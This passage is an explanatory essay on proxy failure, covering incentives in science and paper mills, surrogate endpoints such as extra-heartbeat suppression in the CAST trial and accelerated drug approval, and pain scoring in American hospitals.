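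A second assumption, about how effort affects false positives, also matters. In the 2016 formula, a lab with a power of 1 has a false-positive rate of 1 regardless of effort. Stewart and Plotkin let effort keep false positives low even when a lab's techniques are as powerful as possible, which is more plausible for fields with good instruments. With b₀ and b₁ as above and no replication, they found that careful science was stable only if a field's methods could bring the false-positive rate down to 8% or less. They also assumed that effort makes labs miss some true effects, but this makes careful work harder to sustain, so it cannot explain their more hopeful result.

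Careless science remained stable too, so a field can end up in either state depending on where it starts. The careful state is secure only against small changes in a lab's habits. With the values in Stewart and Plotkin's main simulation, a very careful lab publishes on at most 28% of its projects: the 25% with true hypotheses, plus 4% of the remaining 75%. A lab with minimum effort and the most powerful techniques declares every hypothesis true and publishes on all of its projects. Slackening a little reduces a careful lab's output, but giving up on testing altogether would more than triple it. The simulated labs change their habits only in small steps, so they never give up testing all at once, but real researchers can, for instance by buying a finished paper.

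The two models differ mainly in whether labs that cut corners also run short of plausible ideas. The answer probably depends on the field. In fields with strong theory, careless labs may waste time on hypotheses that better-read competitors would reject, but theory gives careful labs little advantage in fields where almost any correlation counts as a finding. Neither pair of researchers measured this in real laboratories.

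Scientists also care about getting things right. Braganza (2018), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, included this motive in a model where agents compete on a proxy but also value the goal. Corruption levelled off at a point that depended on the strength of that motive and on how much of the goal the proxy captured. Braganza treats the proxy and the goal as two directions and measures their overlap by the cosine of the angle between them. At 60 degrees, work aimed purely at the proxy is half as useful to the goal as work aimed at the goal itself. At 90 degrees it is useless, and beyond that it does harm. Smaldino and McElreath likewise accept that plenty of good science survives, since careers also depend on the quality of people's work and the respect of their colleagues.

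### Testing remedies

Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, used a simulation to study what journals and funders could achieve while universities kept hiring by publication count. The simulated labs needed grants to do research and differed in their false-positive rates. The simulation compared funders that chose the applicant with the most papers, an applicant at random, or the applicant with the lowest false-positive rate.

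Funding by publication record led to a runaway rise in false discoveries. A pure lottery slowed the rise but led to the same result, because it did not counteract selection by hiring committees. Funding the most rigorous applicant worked well, especially when grants were small and labs had to apply often. When grants were very large, early luck mattered more and methods could still eventually deteriorate.

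Journals alone had less influence. Publishing negative results helped only when they were nearly as common, or as prestigious, as positive ones. Peer review made labs more careful only when it caught almost every error. Very good but imperfect review reduced errors in the published literature, but labs remained as careless as before because those that submitted more positive results still published more.

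The simulations suggest that mixed schemes are more promising. One gives about a fifth of grants to the most rigorous applicants and the rest by lottery. Another, a modified lottery, excludes applicants below some standard and draws lots among the rest. Excluding only labs with false-positive rates of 30% or more cut the share of false discoveries by 60% in many cases, compared with a pure lottery or funding by publication record. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, had already proposed a modified lottery, arguing that review panels cannot accurately rank the best proposals and that drawing lots would reduce bias.

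The remedies succeed partly because the model makes generous assumptions. It drops the 2016 model's assumption that rigour slows a lab down, and Smaldino and colleagues acknowledge that restoring it would probably weaken the remedies. The funder can also see each lab's false-positive rate. A real funder would need some proxy for rigour, which would give labs a reason to look rigorous. Still, funders can change their own rules without waiting for universities to agree, whereas the first university to ignore publication counts may suffer for it. The model has only one funder, however, and if there were several, careless labs could apply to the least strict.

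Other reforms change what journals select for. In a registered report, reviewers assess a study's plan before the researchers carry it out, and the journal commits to publishing the result whatever it is. Smaldino and colleagues cite research showing that these reports contain negative results far more often than the general literature does, as one would expect if ordinary publication filters them out. Publishing results regardless of outcome also removes much of the advantage of methods that produce false positives.

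### Rising counts

Researchers now need longer publication lists to get the same jobs. Smaldino and McElreath cite a study in which evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, France's national research organisation, averaged 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. Smaldino and colleagues cite a similar study in which new assistant professors of cognitive psychology in Canada averaged 10 publications in 2006–2011 and 28 by 2016. This job market is small, so a few prolific recruits could have raised the second figure considerably. Across psychology in the United States and Canada, new assistant professors hired between 2010 and 2015 averaged 14 publications, while first-year postdoctoral researchers had fewer than seven.

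Some of the increase reflects genuine collaboration, since papers now have more authors and each author can list the paper. But researchers may collaborate more because their publications are counted, since contributing a little to many projects produces a longer list than contributing a lot to a few. A tighter job market could also raise the averages without any change in how researchers work, by letting committees choose more prolific people.

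Between 1974 and 2014, the words "innovative", "groundbreaking" and "novel" also became at least 25 times as frequent in the abstracts of PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Smaldino and McElreath reasonably doubt that scientists became that much more innovative. Citation counts are also easy to manipulate. Researchers have raised their h-index by citing themselves, and one group showed how easy this is by posting six fake papers that heavily cited the group's work. After Google Scholar indexed the papers, its members' h-indices rose dramatically.

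These figures show that scores have risen and that people can manipulate them. But inflation can leave the ranking of applicants unchanged, so the figures do not show that counts have become a worse guide to quality. Testing for closed failure would require an independent measure of the quality of researchers' work, tracked over the years as hiring became more competitive.

### Paper mills

Some researchers who need publications buy them from paper mills, businesses that write low-quality or fabricated articles in bulk. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of paper mills in the literature. One of their sources was *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the editor responsible for each article.

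They looked for *PLOS ONE* editors who had accepted unusually many papers that the journal later retracted or that readers criticised on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. They also looked for editors whose own submissions went unusually often to these colleagues. They flagged 45 people, or 0.25% of the journal's editors. These editors had handled 1.3% of its articles but 30.2% of those it retracted, and 25 of them had also written articles that it retracted. Members of one closely connected group, active between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their submissions to one another. The journal has since retracted more than half of the articles they accepted.

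Other businesses act as brokers, such as the Academic Research and Development Association, which advertised a list of journals in which it could guarantee publication. Scholarly databases can punish a journal by dropping it from their indexes, but the association's list changed over time, and Richardson and colleagues conclude that such organisations can evade this sanction. This pattern of sanction and evasion is a version of the proxy treadmill.

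Richardson and colleagues also compiled 32,786 suspected paper-mill articles and found their number growing much faster than legitimate science. Suspected mill articles double every 1.5 years (about 59% annual growth) and the whole literature every 15 (about 5%), according to daily.dev's *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, a news aggregator's summary of the study. The mill figure counts only articles that someone has identified as suspicious, so its growth reflects better detection as well as more fraud. Mill output also started from a small base, and growth that fast cannot continue for long.

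In *Confronting the inevitable*, a published reply, Singer (2025) connects the problem to the continuing importance of publication and citation counts. He argues that text-generating AI is bringing the cost of another fraudulent paper close to zero, while peer review remains expensive. *PLOS ONE*'s published editorial records made the investigation possible, but openness can also help the mills. In *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief warns that mills now use openly shared data to fabricate convincing articles.

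*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, January 2026) suggested that the problem might be much bigger in cancer research. The researchers trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of 2,202 retracted paper-mill articles and a similar number of presumably genuine ones, then screened about 2.6 million cancer papers from 1999 to 2024. The model flagged 9.87% of all the papers and 36% of the papers from Chinese institutions. The flagged share rose substantially over the period, even in the top tenth of journals by impact factor.

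A flag means only that the text resembles known paper-mill articles, and Scancar and colleagues do not treat it as proof of misconduct. The model classified 91% of test papers correctly, but the collection is so large that if it wrongly flagged even 4% of genuine papers, that would be roughly 100,000 papers. The genuine examples also came largely from elite journals and Nordic institutions, so the model may partly be detecting routine research. Byrne worked on both this study and the one by Richardson and colleagues, so the two studies are not entirely independent.

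Closer inspection of individual papers also finds high rates of problems in some fields, but not always continued growth. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies* examined 608 papers on a type of brain haemorrhage and judged 243 problematic. The annual number of problematic papers rose quickly until 2017, then levelled off at around 25. Such problems can have innocent causes, and trends in one speciality may not hold elsewhere. Still, the plateau is a reason not to apply a single growth rate to all of science.

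Punishment would have to be very effective to remove the incentive. Grimes, Bauch and Ioannidis (2018), in *Modelling science trustworthiness under publish or perish pressure*, simulated competition for funding among diligent, careless and unethical researchers. With their chosen values and no growth in funding, the unethical group's share shrank only if the detection rate exceeded about 77%. Funding cuts made this worse by increasing the pressure to publish.

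### Dividing up the damage

Selection spreads poor methods because the labs that use them do well. Researchers may also respond to incentives within the rules, for instance by running smaller studies or splitting results across more papers. Fraud involves deception, such as inventing data or buying a paper. The evidence does not show what percentage of the problem each accounts for, and selection is especially hard to separate from researchers' responses to incentives.

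Smaldino and McElreath think selection and deliberate career choices are both at work, but say the evidence is insufficient to settle how much each contributes. As one sign of selection, they note that psychologists widely misunderstand statistical power, in ways that tend to make positive results more likely. Mistakes that hurt careers are much rarer. If researchers were only making shrewd career choices, one would expect less confusion, though people can also be slow to correct a mistake that benefits them. Using Price's formula to separate the two explanations would require following many labs over time and comparing the change caused by some labs growing and others closing with the change in methods inside each lab.

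Fraud is easier to count, but estimates vary widely with the method and the population. Richardson and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which 0.2% of mid-career and 0.5% of early-career American scientists admitted falsifying data in the previous three years. They also cite a survey of medical residents in southwest China, in which 46.7% admitted buying or selling papers, writing them for others or having others write theirs. The surveys asked about different acts, so the gap does not measure a difference in honesty. Scancar and colleagues cite an estimate that 3% of papers in biology and medicine come from paper mills.

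Honest research can produce more false findings than fraud does. In the 2016 model, 36% of the results published by even the careful labs at the start are false, although that figure depends on the assumption that only one hypothesis in ten is true. If roughly 3% of biomedical papers come from mills, fraud probably accounts for a minority of false findings in biomedicine as a whole. Its share could be far higher in gastric, bone and liver cancer research, where Scancar and colleagues found that flagged papers were over-represented.

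## Medicine: laboratory measures in place of survival

Finding out whether a drug prolongs life can take thousands of patients and several years. Companies, doctors and drug regulators therefore often judge a drug by a surrogate endpoint, a laboratory value or other sign that stands in for living longer or feeling better. Common examples are cholesterol, blood sugar and tumour size. Such a measure can fail without any cheating, because a drug can improve it exactly as the manufacturer reports and still shorten patients' lives.

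### Extra heartbeats

Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats, which start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, before the next normal beat is due. Most people do not notice them. By the early 1980s, several studies had found that survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die, even after researchers allowed for how well the heart was pumping. Some patients had also died suddenly while wearing portable heart monitors, and about 80% of these recordings showed a very fast ventricular rhythm that broke down into fibrillation, a quivering in which the heart pumps no blood. Sometimes an extra beat had set it off.

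Cardiologists already had drugs that suppressed extra beats, so they had reason to hope that the drugs would prevent sudden deaths. The goal was the patients' survival, and the proxy was the number of extra beats on a monitor. In the mid-1980s, the US Food and Drug Administration approved two drugs, flecainide and encainide, that greatly reduced that number. It approved them for life-threatening rhythms and for milder ones that caused symptoms, but doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other purposes. In a survey of American cardiologists, about half of the 252 who replied gave antiarrhythmic drugs of some kind to heart attack survivors whose extra beats caused few or no symptoms. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) cites manufacturers' estimates that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide by April 1989.

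Doctors knew that these drugs could be dangerous. *How the university cardiologist treats ventricular premature beats* (1985) surveyed 65 university cardiologists, and 98% had seen an antiarrhythmic drug make a patient's rhythm worse. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* re-examines a small trial of a related drug, lorcainide, that also gave an early warning. After six weeks, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still available for testing had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But 9 of the 48 patients who started on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of the 47 on placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was an effective antiarrhythmic and added that they had not designed the study to measure survival. The rhythm measurements excluded patients who had died, so the drug may have looked better partly because some of the sickest patients were missing. The trial took place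 around 1980, but its results were not published until 1993.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute set up the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out whether suppressing extra beats saved lives. It first paid for a pilot study because too little was known in 1981–1982 about which drugs worked best, according to a trial record from Washington University in St. Louis. The pilot compared four drugs with placebo in 502 patients. The main trial began in June 1987 at 27 centres, with a target of 4,400 patients, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a copy of the trial's registry entry.

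Patients were eligible if they had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour (American College of Cardiology, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 2010). Everyone first tried encainide, flecainide or a third drug, moricizine, to see whether it suppressed their extra beats. By the end of March 1989, investigators had recruited 2,309 people, 1,727 of whom had taken a drug that suppressed their extra beats. They randomly assigned this group to keep taking an active drug or switch to placebo, without telling patients or doctors which. CAST was a favourable test of the theory because every patient in the drug group had already shown the desired response on the monitor.

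In April 1989, the trial's safety board reviewed the interim results for encainide and flecainide. The *Preliminary report* (1989) gives 56 deaths among 730 patients on the drugs and 22 among 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial after an average follow-up of ten months. The final count, which NEJM Journal Watch (1991) also reports, included a few more patients.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
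|---|---|---|
| Patients randomised | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused about one additional death for every 21 people who took them. If all 200,000 American users had faced the same added risk, about 9,700 of them would have died from it within ten months. The real number is unknown because many users were unlike the patients in CAST.

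A doctor treating such patients would have had little chance of noticing the harm. Extra beats became rarer, and non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were about equally common in the treated and placebo groups. Some heart attack survivors die whatever their doctors do, so a single death would not have shown that a drug was responsible. Comparing treated patients with those in older studies would have made the drugs look less harmful than they were. *Events in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial* (1991) reports that only 3.9% of the placebo group died within a year, a low figure by the standards of earlier research.

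Moricizine had not shown a clear excess of deaths by 1989, so the investigators kept testing it. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) describes how they changed the rules to recruit patients at greater risk of serious arrhythmias. They stopped this second trial early as well, in August 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 patients had died on moricizine and 3 without it. The original CAST had no placebo group during its opening phase, so the table omits any deaths that encainide or flecainide caused in that phase.

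### A marker of risk and a separate danger

Frequent extra heartbeats were a sign that a patient was likely to die, but suppressing them would not necessarily remove the risk. Scarred heart muscle can produce extra beats and also make fatal rhythms more likely. If the scar causes both, a drug can suppress the extra beats and leave the danger unchanged. Cardiologists had considered this possibility, and some thought that the monitor recordings and statistical adjustments had ruled it out.

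The drugs also had a harmful effect that the monitors did not reveal in advance. Maloney explained that an antiarrhythmic can turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or make fibrillation easier to trigger when part of the heart is short of blood. The final CAST analysis did not establish the exact mechanism. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* (2025) attributes the deaths to scarring and to remaining areas of poor blood supply, which were common when fewer patients had operations to reopen their arteries.

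CAST measured only the drugs' net effect on deaths, so it does not show that extra beats are harmless. Suppressing them might have prevented some deaths while the drugs caused a larger number of others. Maloney pointed out that beta blockers, another class of heart drug, had improved survival in patients with these arrhythmias, apparently for reasons unrelated to suppressing extra beats. A comparison based only on extra beats could therefore have favoured the drugs tested in CAST over beta blockers, even though the CAST drugs increased deaths.

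This is causal failure in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense. Abnormal heartbeats were linked to death among untreated patients, but treatment removed that link. Competition between drugs also adds some selection. If companies develop whichever compounds suppress the most abnormal beats, they will favour powerful drugs, including those that also affect the heart in other ways.

### When a surrogate is valid

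In 1989, the year CAST stopped its first two drugs, the biostatistician Ross Prentice published a strict definition of a valid surrogate. Write Z for the treatment a patient receives, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome, such as death. P(T | S) means the probability of T given S. Prentice required that a treatment affect the surrogate if and only if it affects the true outcome, so that

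P(S | Z) = P(S) exactly when P(T | Z) = P(T)

For a surrogate that is simply present or absent, two conditions guarantee this:

P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The first condition is that the surrogate carries information about the outcome. The second is that once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment the patient received does not help us predict the outcome. DeMets says more simply in *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials* that the surrogate must predict the clinical outcome and capture every effect the treatment has on it.

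Suppose, with invented numbers, that a trial has 1,000 patients in each group. Half of each group have badly scarred hearts, which cause frequent extra beats and a 10% risk of death. The others have few extra beats and a 4% risk. A drug suppresses the extra beats in 400 of the 500 scarred patients who take it, but it leaves the scars unchanged and adds 3 percentage points to the risk of death for everyone who takes it.

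| | Placebo | Drug |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent extra beats | 500 patients, 50 deaths (10%) | 100 patients, 13 deaths (13%) |
| Few extra beats | 500 patients, 20 deaths (4%) | 900 patients, 87 deaths (9.7%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 patients, 70 deaths (7%) | 1,000 patients, 100 deaths (10%) |

The drug cuts the number of people with frequent extra beats by 80% and raises deaths by 43%. A doctor who assumed that the extra beats caused the deaths would have predicted that deaths would fall from 70 to 46. The first condition holds, since patients with frequent extra beats die more often in both groups. The second fails, because patients with few extra beats have a 4% risk of death on placebo and a 9.7% risk on the drug. A strong correlation between marker and outcome, even within each group of a randomised trial, is therefore not enough to show that a drug that improves the marker will improve the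 outcome.

Fleming and DeMets (1996), in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, likewise hold that a treatment's effect on the surrogate must reliably predict its effect on the clinical outcome. This is hard to establish because testing Prentice's second condition requires a trial that measures survival, after which the surrogate is no longer needed for that drug. The surrogate is useful for judging the next drug, which may have side effects the earlier ones lacked. Validation is therefore most convincing when several treatments that work in different ways all show the same relation between surrogate and outcome.

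### Cholesterol and HIV

Torcetrapib failed much as the CAST drugs did. People with more HDL ("good") cholesterol have fewer heart attacks, and Pfizer developed the drug to raise it. The ILLUMINATE trial gave 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease a statin, a standard cholesterol-lowering drug, and gave half of them torcetrapib as well. After a year, torcetrapib had raised HDL by 72%. But by the time Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006, 93 people had died in the torcetrapib group and 59 in the other. The drug also raised blood pressure, which may explain some of the harm. Dalcetrapib, a later drug of the same type, raised HDL by about a third without preventing heart attacks, which suggests that HDL was a poor target even without torcetrapib's side effects.

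LDL cholesterol has a much better record. In a Scandinavian trial published in 1994, 4,444 patients with heart disease took either the statin simvastatin or a placebo. Simvastatin lowered LDL by 35%, and over about five years 182 patients taking it died, compared with 256 taking the placebo. A 2010 analysis by the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled 26 statin trials with about 170,000 participants. For each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL, major events such as heart attacks and strokes fell by about a fifth, and deaths from all causes by about a tenth. Drugs that lower LDL by other routes have also reduced heart attacks, so the benefit does not seem to depend on some other property of statins.

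Torcetrapib lowered LDL by 25%, but more patients died taking it than in the control group. LDL is a good surrogate for survival when a drug's other effects are mild, but measuring it does not reveal unrelated dangers in a new drug.

For HIV, the marker is viral load, the amount of virus in the blood. A trial of 1,156 patients, published in 1997, compared two older drugs with the same two plus a third, indinavir. Adding indinavir lowered viral load much further. Over about nine months, 6% of patients on three drugs developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of those on two. Deaths alone were 1.4% and 3.1%. The FDA later accepted lasting suppression of the virus as grounds for fully approving HIV drugs. Viral load is closer to the cause of the disease than extra heartbeats are, because the virus itself destroys the immune system. HIV drugs can still have dangerous side effects that viral load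 does not reveal, but untreated HIV is so deadly that the benefit of suppressing it usually outweighs them.

### Why everyone relies on the marker

*When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, by DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, describes the resources needed for trials of patient-centred outcomes as a "powerful incentive" to look for smaller and shorter designs. A company would need about 14,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 3% to 2.25%, but only a few dozen to show that a drug suppresses extra heartbeats in three-quarters of patients. A company that insisted on survival data would probably reach the market years after a rival that did not.

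Each party's reliance on the marker makes it easier for the next party to rely on it. Companies measure what the regulator will accept, and the regulator consults specialists who have often spent their careers studying the marker. Guideline committees work from published trials, most of which may report only the marker. Insurers find it hard to refuse a drug that a regulator has approved and guidelines recommend. US state Medicaid programmes, which insure people on low incomes, must cover almost every approved drug whose maker joins a federal rebate scheme. Doctors can see the marker improve in their own patients but cannot tell which deaths they have prevented. A cardiologist who left frequent extra heartbeats untreated in 1986 might also have had to explain that decision if the patient died.

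Commercial interests shaped this consensus. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) contrasts two accounts of the CAST drugs. The philosopher Jeremy Howick argues that doctors trusted an incomplete theory of how the heart works when they should have waited for randomised trials. Another philosopher, Bennett Holman, puts more blame on the drug companies. He describes a conference that the FDA and the companies organised on what evidence the agency should require. Joel Morganroth, a cardiologist with industry funding, led the expert panel, and most speakers favoured suppression of extra beats as the measure. The FDA accepted this measure, although several of its members said it did not guarantee a benefit to patients. Even Bernard Lown, a prominent supporter of the theory, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment. Companies then paid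 for seminars by sympathetic researchers and published the same favourable study several times.

The two accounts are compatible. No company faked the suppression of extra beats, and the drugs would have been just as deadly without advertising. Marketing and industry-funded expertise mattered because they helped get the measure accepted and brought the drugs to many more patients. Leefmann assumes for the sake of argument that Holman's history is correct, so his paper does not independently confirm it. But prescribing after CAST supports Holman on one point. Sales of Mexitil, a related drug that CAST had not tested, rose by 45% the following year, although the trial had given doctors reason to be wary of it too. AHRQ's *Doctors are prescribing fewer and safer antiarrhythmic drugs than in the 1980s*, a summary from a US government health research agency, reports that doctors moved slowly towards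 less risky drugs.

Some cardiologists now think the correction went too far. The preliminary report stated that nobody knew whether its results applied to other kinds of patient. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (2026) accepts the warning against giving flecainide after a heart attack, but argues that doctors extended it to many other heart conditions without direct evidence.

### Whether a drug regulator is a central optimiser

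The FDA is the closest thing to a central optimiser here. It decides which measures it will accept as evidence for approving a drug, can change them and can remove a drug from the market. No university or journal has comparable power over publication counts. But the FDA does not regulate medical practice, as Maloney noted, so it cannot stop doctors from treating a marker even if it has never approved a drug for that purpose. Regulators in other countries make their own decisions. Patients suffer most of the harm when a measure fails, although a disaster also damages the agency's reputation.

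The FDA also faces pressure both to keep harmful drugs off the market and to approve good ones quickly. The public may eventually learn who died from a harmful drug, but people who die waiting for a good one are much harder to identify, though patient groups can draw attention to them, as AIDS activists did in the late 1980s. A regulator can therefore change the proxy, but its reasons for doing so depend partly on which deaths people notice.

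A public research institute with no drug to sell chose to check the proxy against the goal by funding CAST. Two of the drugs it tested were already on the market, and a company selling them had much less reason to pay for such a trial, since a good result would mostly confirm what its customers believed and a bad one would destroy its sales.

### Approval first, confirmation later

The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, largely in response to AIDS. The programme lets the agency approve a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the company must then run a trial to confirm that benefit. Most recent accelerated approvals have been for cancer drugs, usually because the drugs shrank tumours.

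Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), in *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, followed 46 accelerated approvals granted from 2013 to 2017 for more than five years each. The FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still unresolved. Confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 20 (43%) of the 46, so at least nine conversions rested on other evidence. Among all the conversions they examined from 2013 to 2023, 40% relied on overall survival. Another 44% relied on progression-free survival, the time before a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies, which is itself a surrogate, like the measures behind the original approvals.

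The other 26 drugs may still have been useful. Patients in a comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer grows, which can hide an effect on survival, and some trials had not finished. But after five years, patients and doctors still lacked evidence of the benefit for which the drugs had received early approval.

Withdrawal can take even longer when a company resists. In 2011, the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth. In a larger trial reported in 2019, the drug neither reduced premature births nor improved newborns' health, but it stayed on the market until April 2023. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before granting accelerated approval. It also made companies report their progress every six months and simplified withdrawal. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA said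 it would generally expect such a trial to have begun enrolling patients and to have a realistic completion date.

The European Union has a similar scheme, conditional marketing authorisation, but each authorisation lasts only a year unless regulators renew it. A company must ask to stay on the market, whereas in the United States the FDA must act to remove it. Renewal can still become routine. The European Commission authorised Translarna, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, in 2014 and refused to renew it only in March 2025, after later trials had failed to confirm its benefit. Since January 2025, EU countries have also jointly assessed how new cancer drugs compare with existing treatments. These assessments do not decide prices or coverage, but they give national health systems a shared account of the evidence and its gaps, which makes it easier for any one of them to question a surrogate.

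The best argument for early approval is that patients also die while regulators wait for survival data. The FDA approved imatinib for chronic myeloid leukaemia in 2001 because it returned patients' blood to normal, well before anyone could know how long they would live. In the main trial of newly diagnosed patients, about 83% of those assigned to imatinib were alive after ten years. Before the drug, most people with the disease died within several years unless a bone marrow transplant succeeded. Requiring proof of longer survival would have denied many patients the drug.

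The strength of this argument depends on how often the surrogate is right and how quickly regulators correct mistakes. Suppose that a good drug saves 1,000 lives a year, a bad one causes 1,000 deaths a year, and waiting for survival data takes three years. If the regulator approves drugs early and removes every bad one after three years, early approval saves lives overall as long as more than half of the drugs are good. If bad drugs stay on the market for ten years, more than 77% must be good. Most failed cancer drugs probably do less harm than the bad drugs in this example, since many just do not work, and patients with no other treatment may reasonably accept a greater risk.

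## Medicine: pain scores in American hospitals

No laboratory test measures pain, so doctors and nurses ask patients to rate it from 0, for none, to 10, for the worst they can imagine. The rating reflects fairly well how much someone is hurting but is a poor guide to treatment. Two patients who both say 7 may need different treatment, and one may be too drowsy to take more of a strong drug safely. The goal is to relieve suffering without causing greater harm. From the 1990s, several American organisations began to reward hospitals for asking about pain, for recording the answer, or for patients' later opinions of how well staff had controlled it. Critics have since blamed these measures for the overprescribing of opioids, the class of painkillers that includes morphine and oxycodone.

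### Five separate decisions

The campaign began as a response to neglect. Clark, a Jesuit priest who writes on medical ethics, describes a long run of articles, starting with a 1973 study of hospital inpatients, that found widespread undertreatment of pain. The American Pain Society, a professional body, wanted hospitals to notice the problem. *Pain as the fifth vital sign* credits the slogan to James Campbell, a former president of the society (not the psychologist behind Campbell's law), who introduced it in 1996. He wanted staff to check pain as regularly as temperature, pulse, breathing and blood pressure. The society could promote the idea, but it could not control how hospitals used pain scores.

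The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals and clinics for military veterans, adopted the slogan in 1999. It required staff to record a pain score at every clinical visit and expected a score of 4 or more to lead to a fuller assessment and prompt treatment. Managers could check that a score had been recorded much more easily than they could check whether the doctor had responded sensibly.

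The Joint Commission, a private body that accredits hospitals, introduced pain standards in 2001. Relias Media's *Pain management* reports that the commission developed them over two years with the University of Wisconsin's medical school, and that they made the assessment and management of pain a patient's right. Hospitals now had to comply to be accredited, and most rely on accreditation to qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. So a hospital could not safely stop collecting pain scores, even if it thought them useless. The commission could inspect charts and procedures, but it did not choose anyone's treatment. In 2016 it denied that its standards had ever pushed doctors to prescribe opioids or required them to bring scores down to zero.

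Medicare added a different measure, a patient survey known as HCAHPS. It asked people after they left hospital how often staff had controlled their pain well and how often staff had done everything they could to help. Medicare began publishing hospitals' results in 2008 and tied some of its payments to them in October 2012. It wanted hospitals to compete on patients' experience, but it could not stop managers from using the results to judge individual doctors, though it had not designed the survey for that.

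Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, describe how Purdue Pharma launched OxyContin, a slow-release form of oxycodone, in January 1996. Purdue's sales force promoted the drug to family doctors for long-term pain unrelated to cancer, and falsely claimed that it was less prone to abuse than other opioids. In a 1999 plan, the company set out to persuade health professionals to "aggressively treat both non-cancer pain and cancer pain". According to a federal audit published in 2003, Purdue also helped pay for the Joint Commission's teaching on pain, so its marketing was not entirely separate from the campaign for better pain care.

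The Joint Commission and Medicare each eventually changed their own rules, but neither could withdraw the other's or remove pain scoring from medical training and hospital software.

### Scores without treatment

If the score was driving prescriptions, doctors would probably have treated more pain once they had to record it. Researchers tested this at a veterans' clinic in Los Angeles by comparing notes from 300 randomly chosen visits before the 1999 rule with notes from 300 after it. The visits covered all 15 of the clinic's primary care providers.

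| What the notes recorded | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's assessment of the patient's account of pain | 49.3% | 48.7% |
| Physical examination for pain | 26.3% | 26.0% |
| Orders for tests to assess pain | 11.7% | 8.3% |
| New painkiller | 8.7% | 11.0% |
| Change to an existing painkiller | 6.7% | 4.3% |
| Other treatment for pain | 11.7% | 13.7% |
| Follow-up plan | 10.0% | 8.7% |

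None of the differences was statistically significant. Of the 79 patients who reported substantial pain (a score of 4 or more) after the rule took effect, 52% received no new treatment at that visit, and the notes for 22% showed no attention to pain. The study covered one clinic, and its sample was too small to rule out a rise of several percentage points in new prescriptions. But the results suggest that neglect of pain continued after staff began recording scores, and they give no sign that doctors prescribed a drug whenever the score was high.

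The scores were sometimes unreliable. In a separate study of outpatient clinics, staff recorded a numerical score in 98% of cases, but about half of those patients said staff had asked them to describe their pain in words instead of rating it from 0 to 10. Staff had presumably converted the words into numbers, and these scores tended to understate the pain. An emergency medicine specialist quoted in *New approaches to pain ease discomfort, distress* complained that most emergency departments recorded pain on arrival for the Joint Commission but did not assess it again after treatment. A score on arrival satisfies an inspector looking for a number, but it cannot show whether treatment relieved the patient's pain.

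These are signs of proxy failure, but of a kind that leads to too little treatment. Hospitals could satisfy the rule by recording pain without relieving it. National figures are consistent with this. In 2004, 53% of inpatients told Gallup they were very satisfied with how staff had managed their pain, and the figure had not improved since 2002, despite the new standards. The American Pain Society revised its recommendations in 2005. One of the people behind the revision told Relias Media that there had been "enormous progress in making pain visible" but that doctors now had to change how they treated it (*Pain management QI recommendations updated*).

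Scoring can work better as part of a larger programme. *Three-year hospital-wide pain management system implementation at a tertiary medical center* surveyed inpatients with pain at one hospital. The share reporting severe pain fell from 43% in 2018 to 13% in 2019, then rose to 23% in 2020. The hospital had introduced a whole pain management system, so the decline cannot be attributed to scoring alone. Longer-lasting pain became more common over the same period.

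### Treating the number

A cancer hospital in Florida took the opposite course and adopted a protocol in which the patient's pain score determined treatment. Doctors there reported in 2005 that average satisfaction with pain treatment had risen from 4.13 to 4.38 out of 5. Over the same period, cases of dangerous sedation from opioids rose from 11.0 to 24.5 per 100,000 inpatient days.

In 94% of the sedation cases, staff had noted before the emergency that the patient was becoming less alert. The information needed to prevent harm was often in the chart, but the pain score omitted it. This resembles the model that Neth criticises, in which an optimiser sacrifices whatever the proxy omits.

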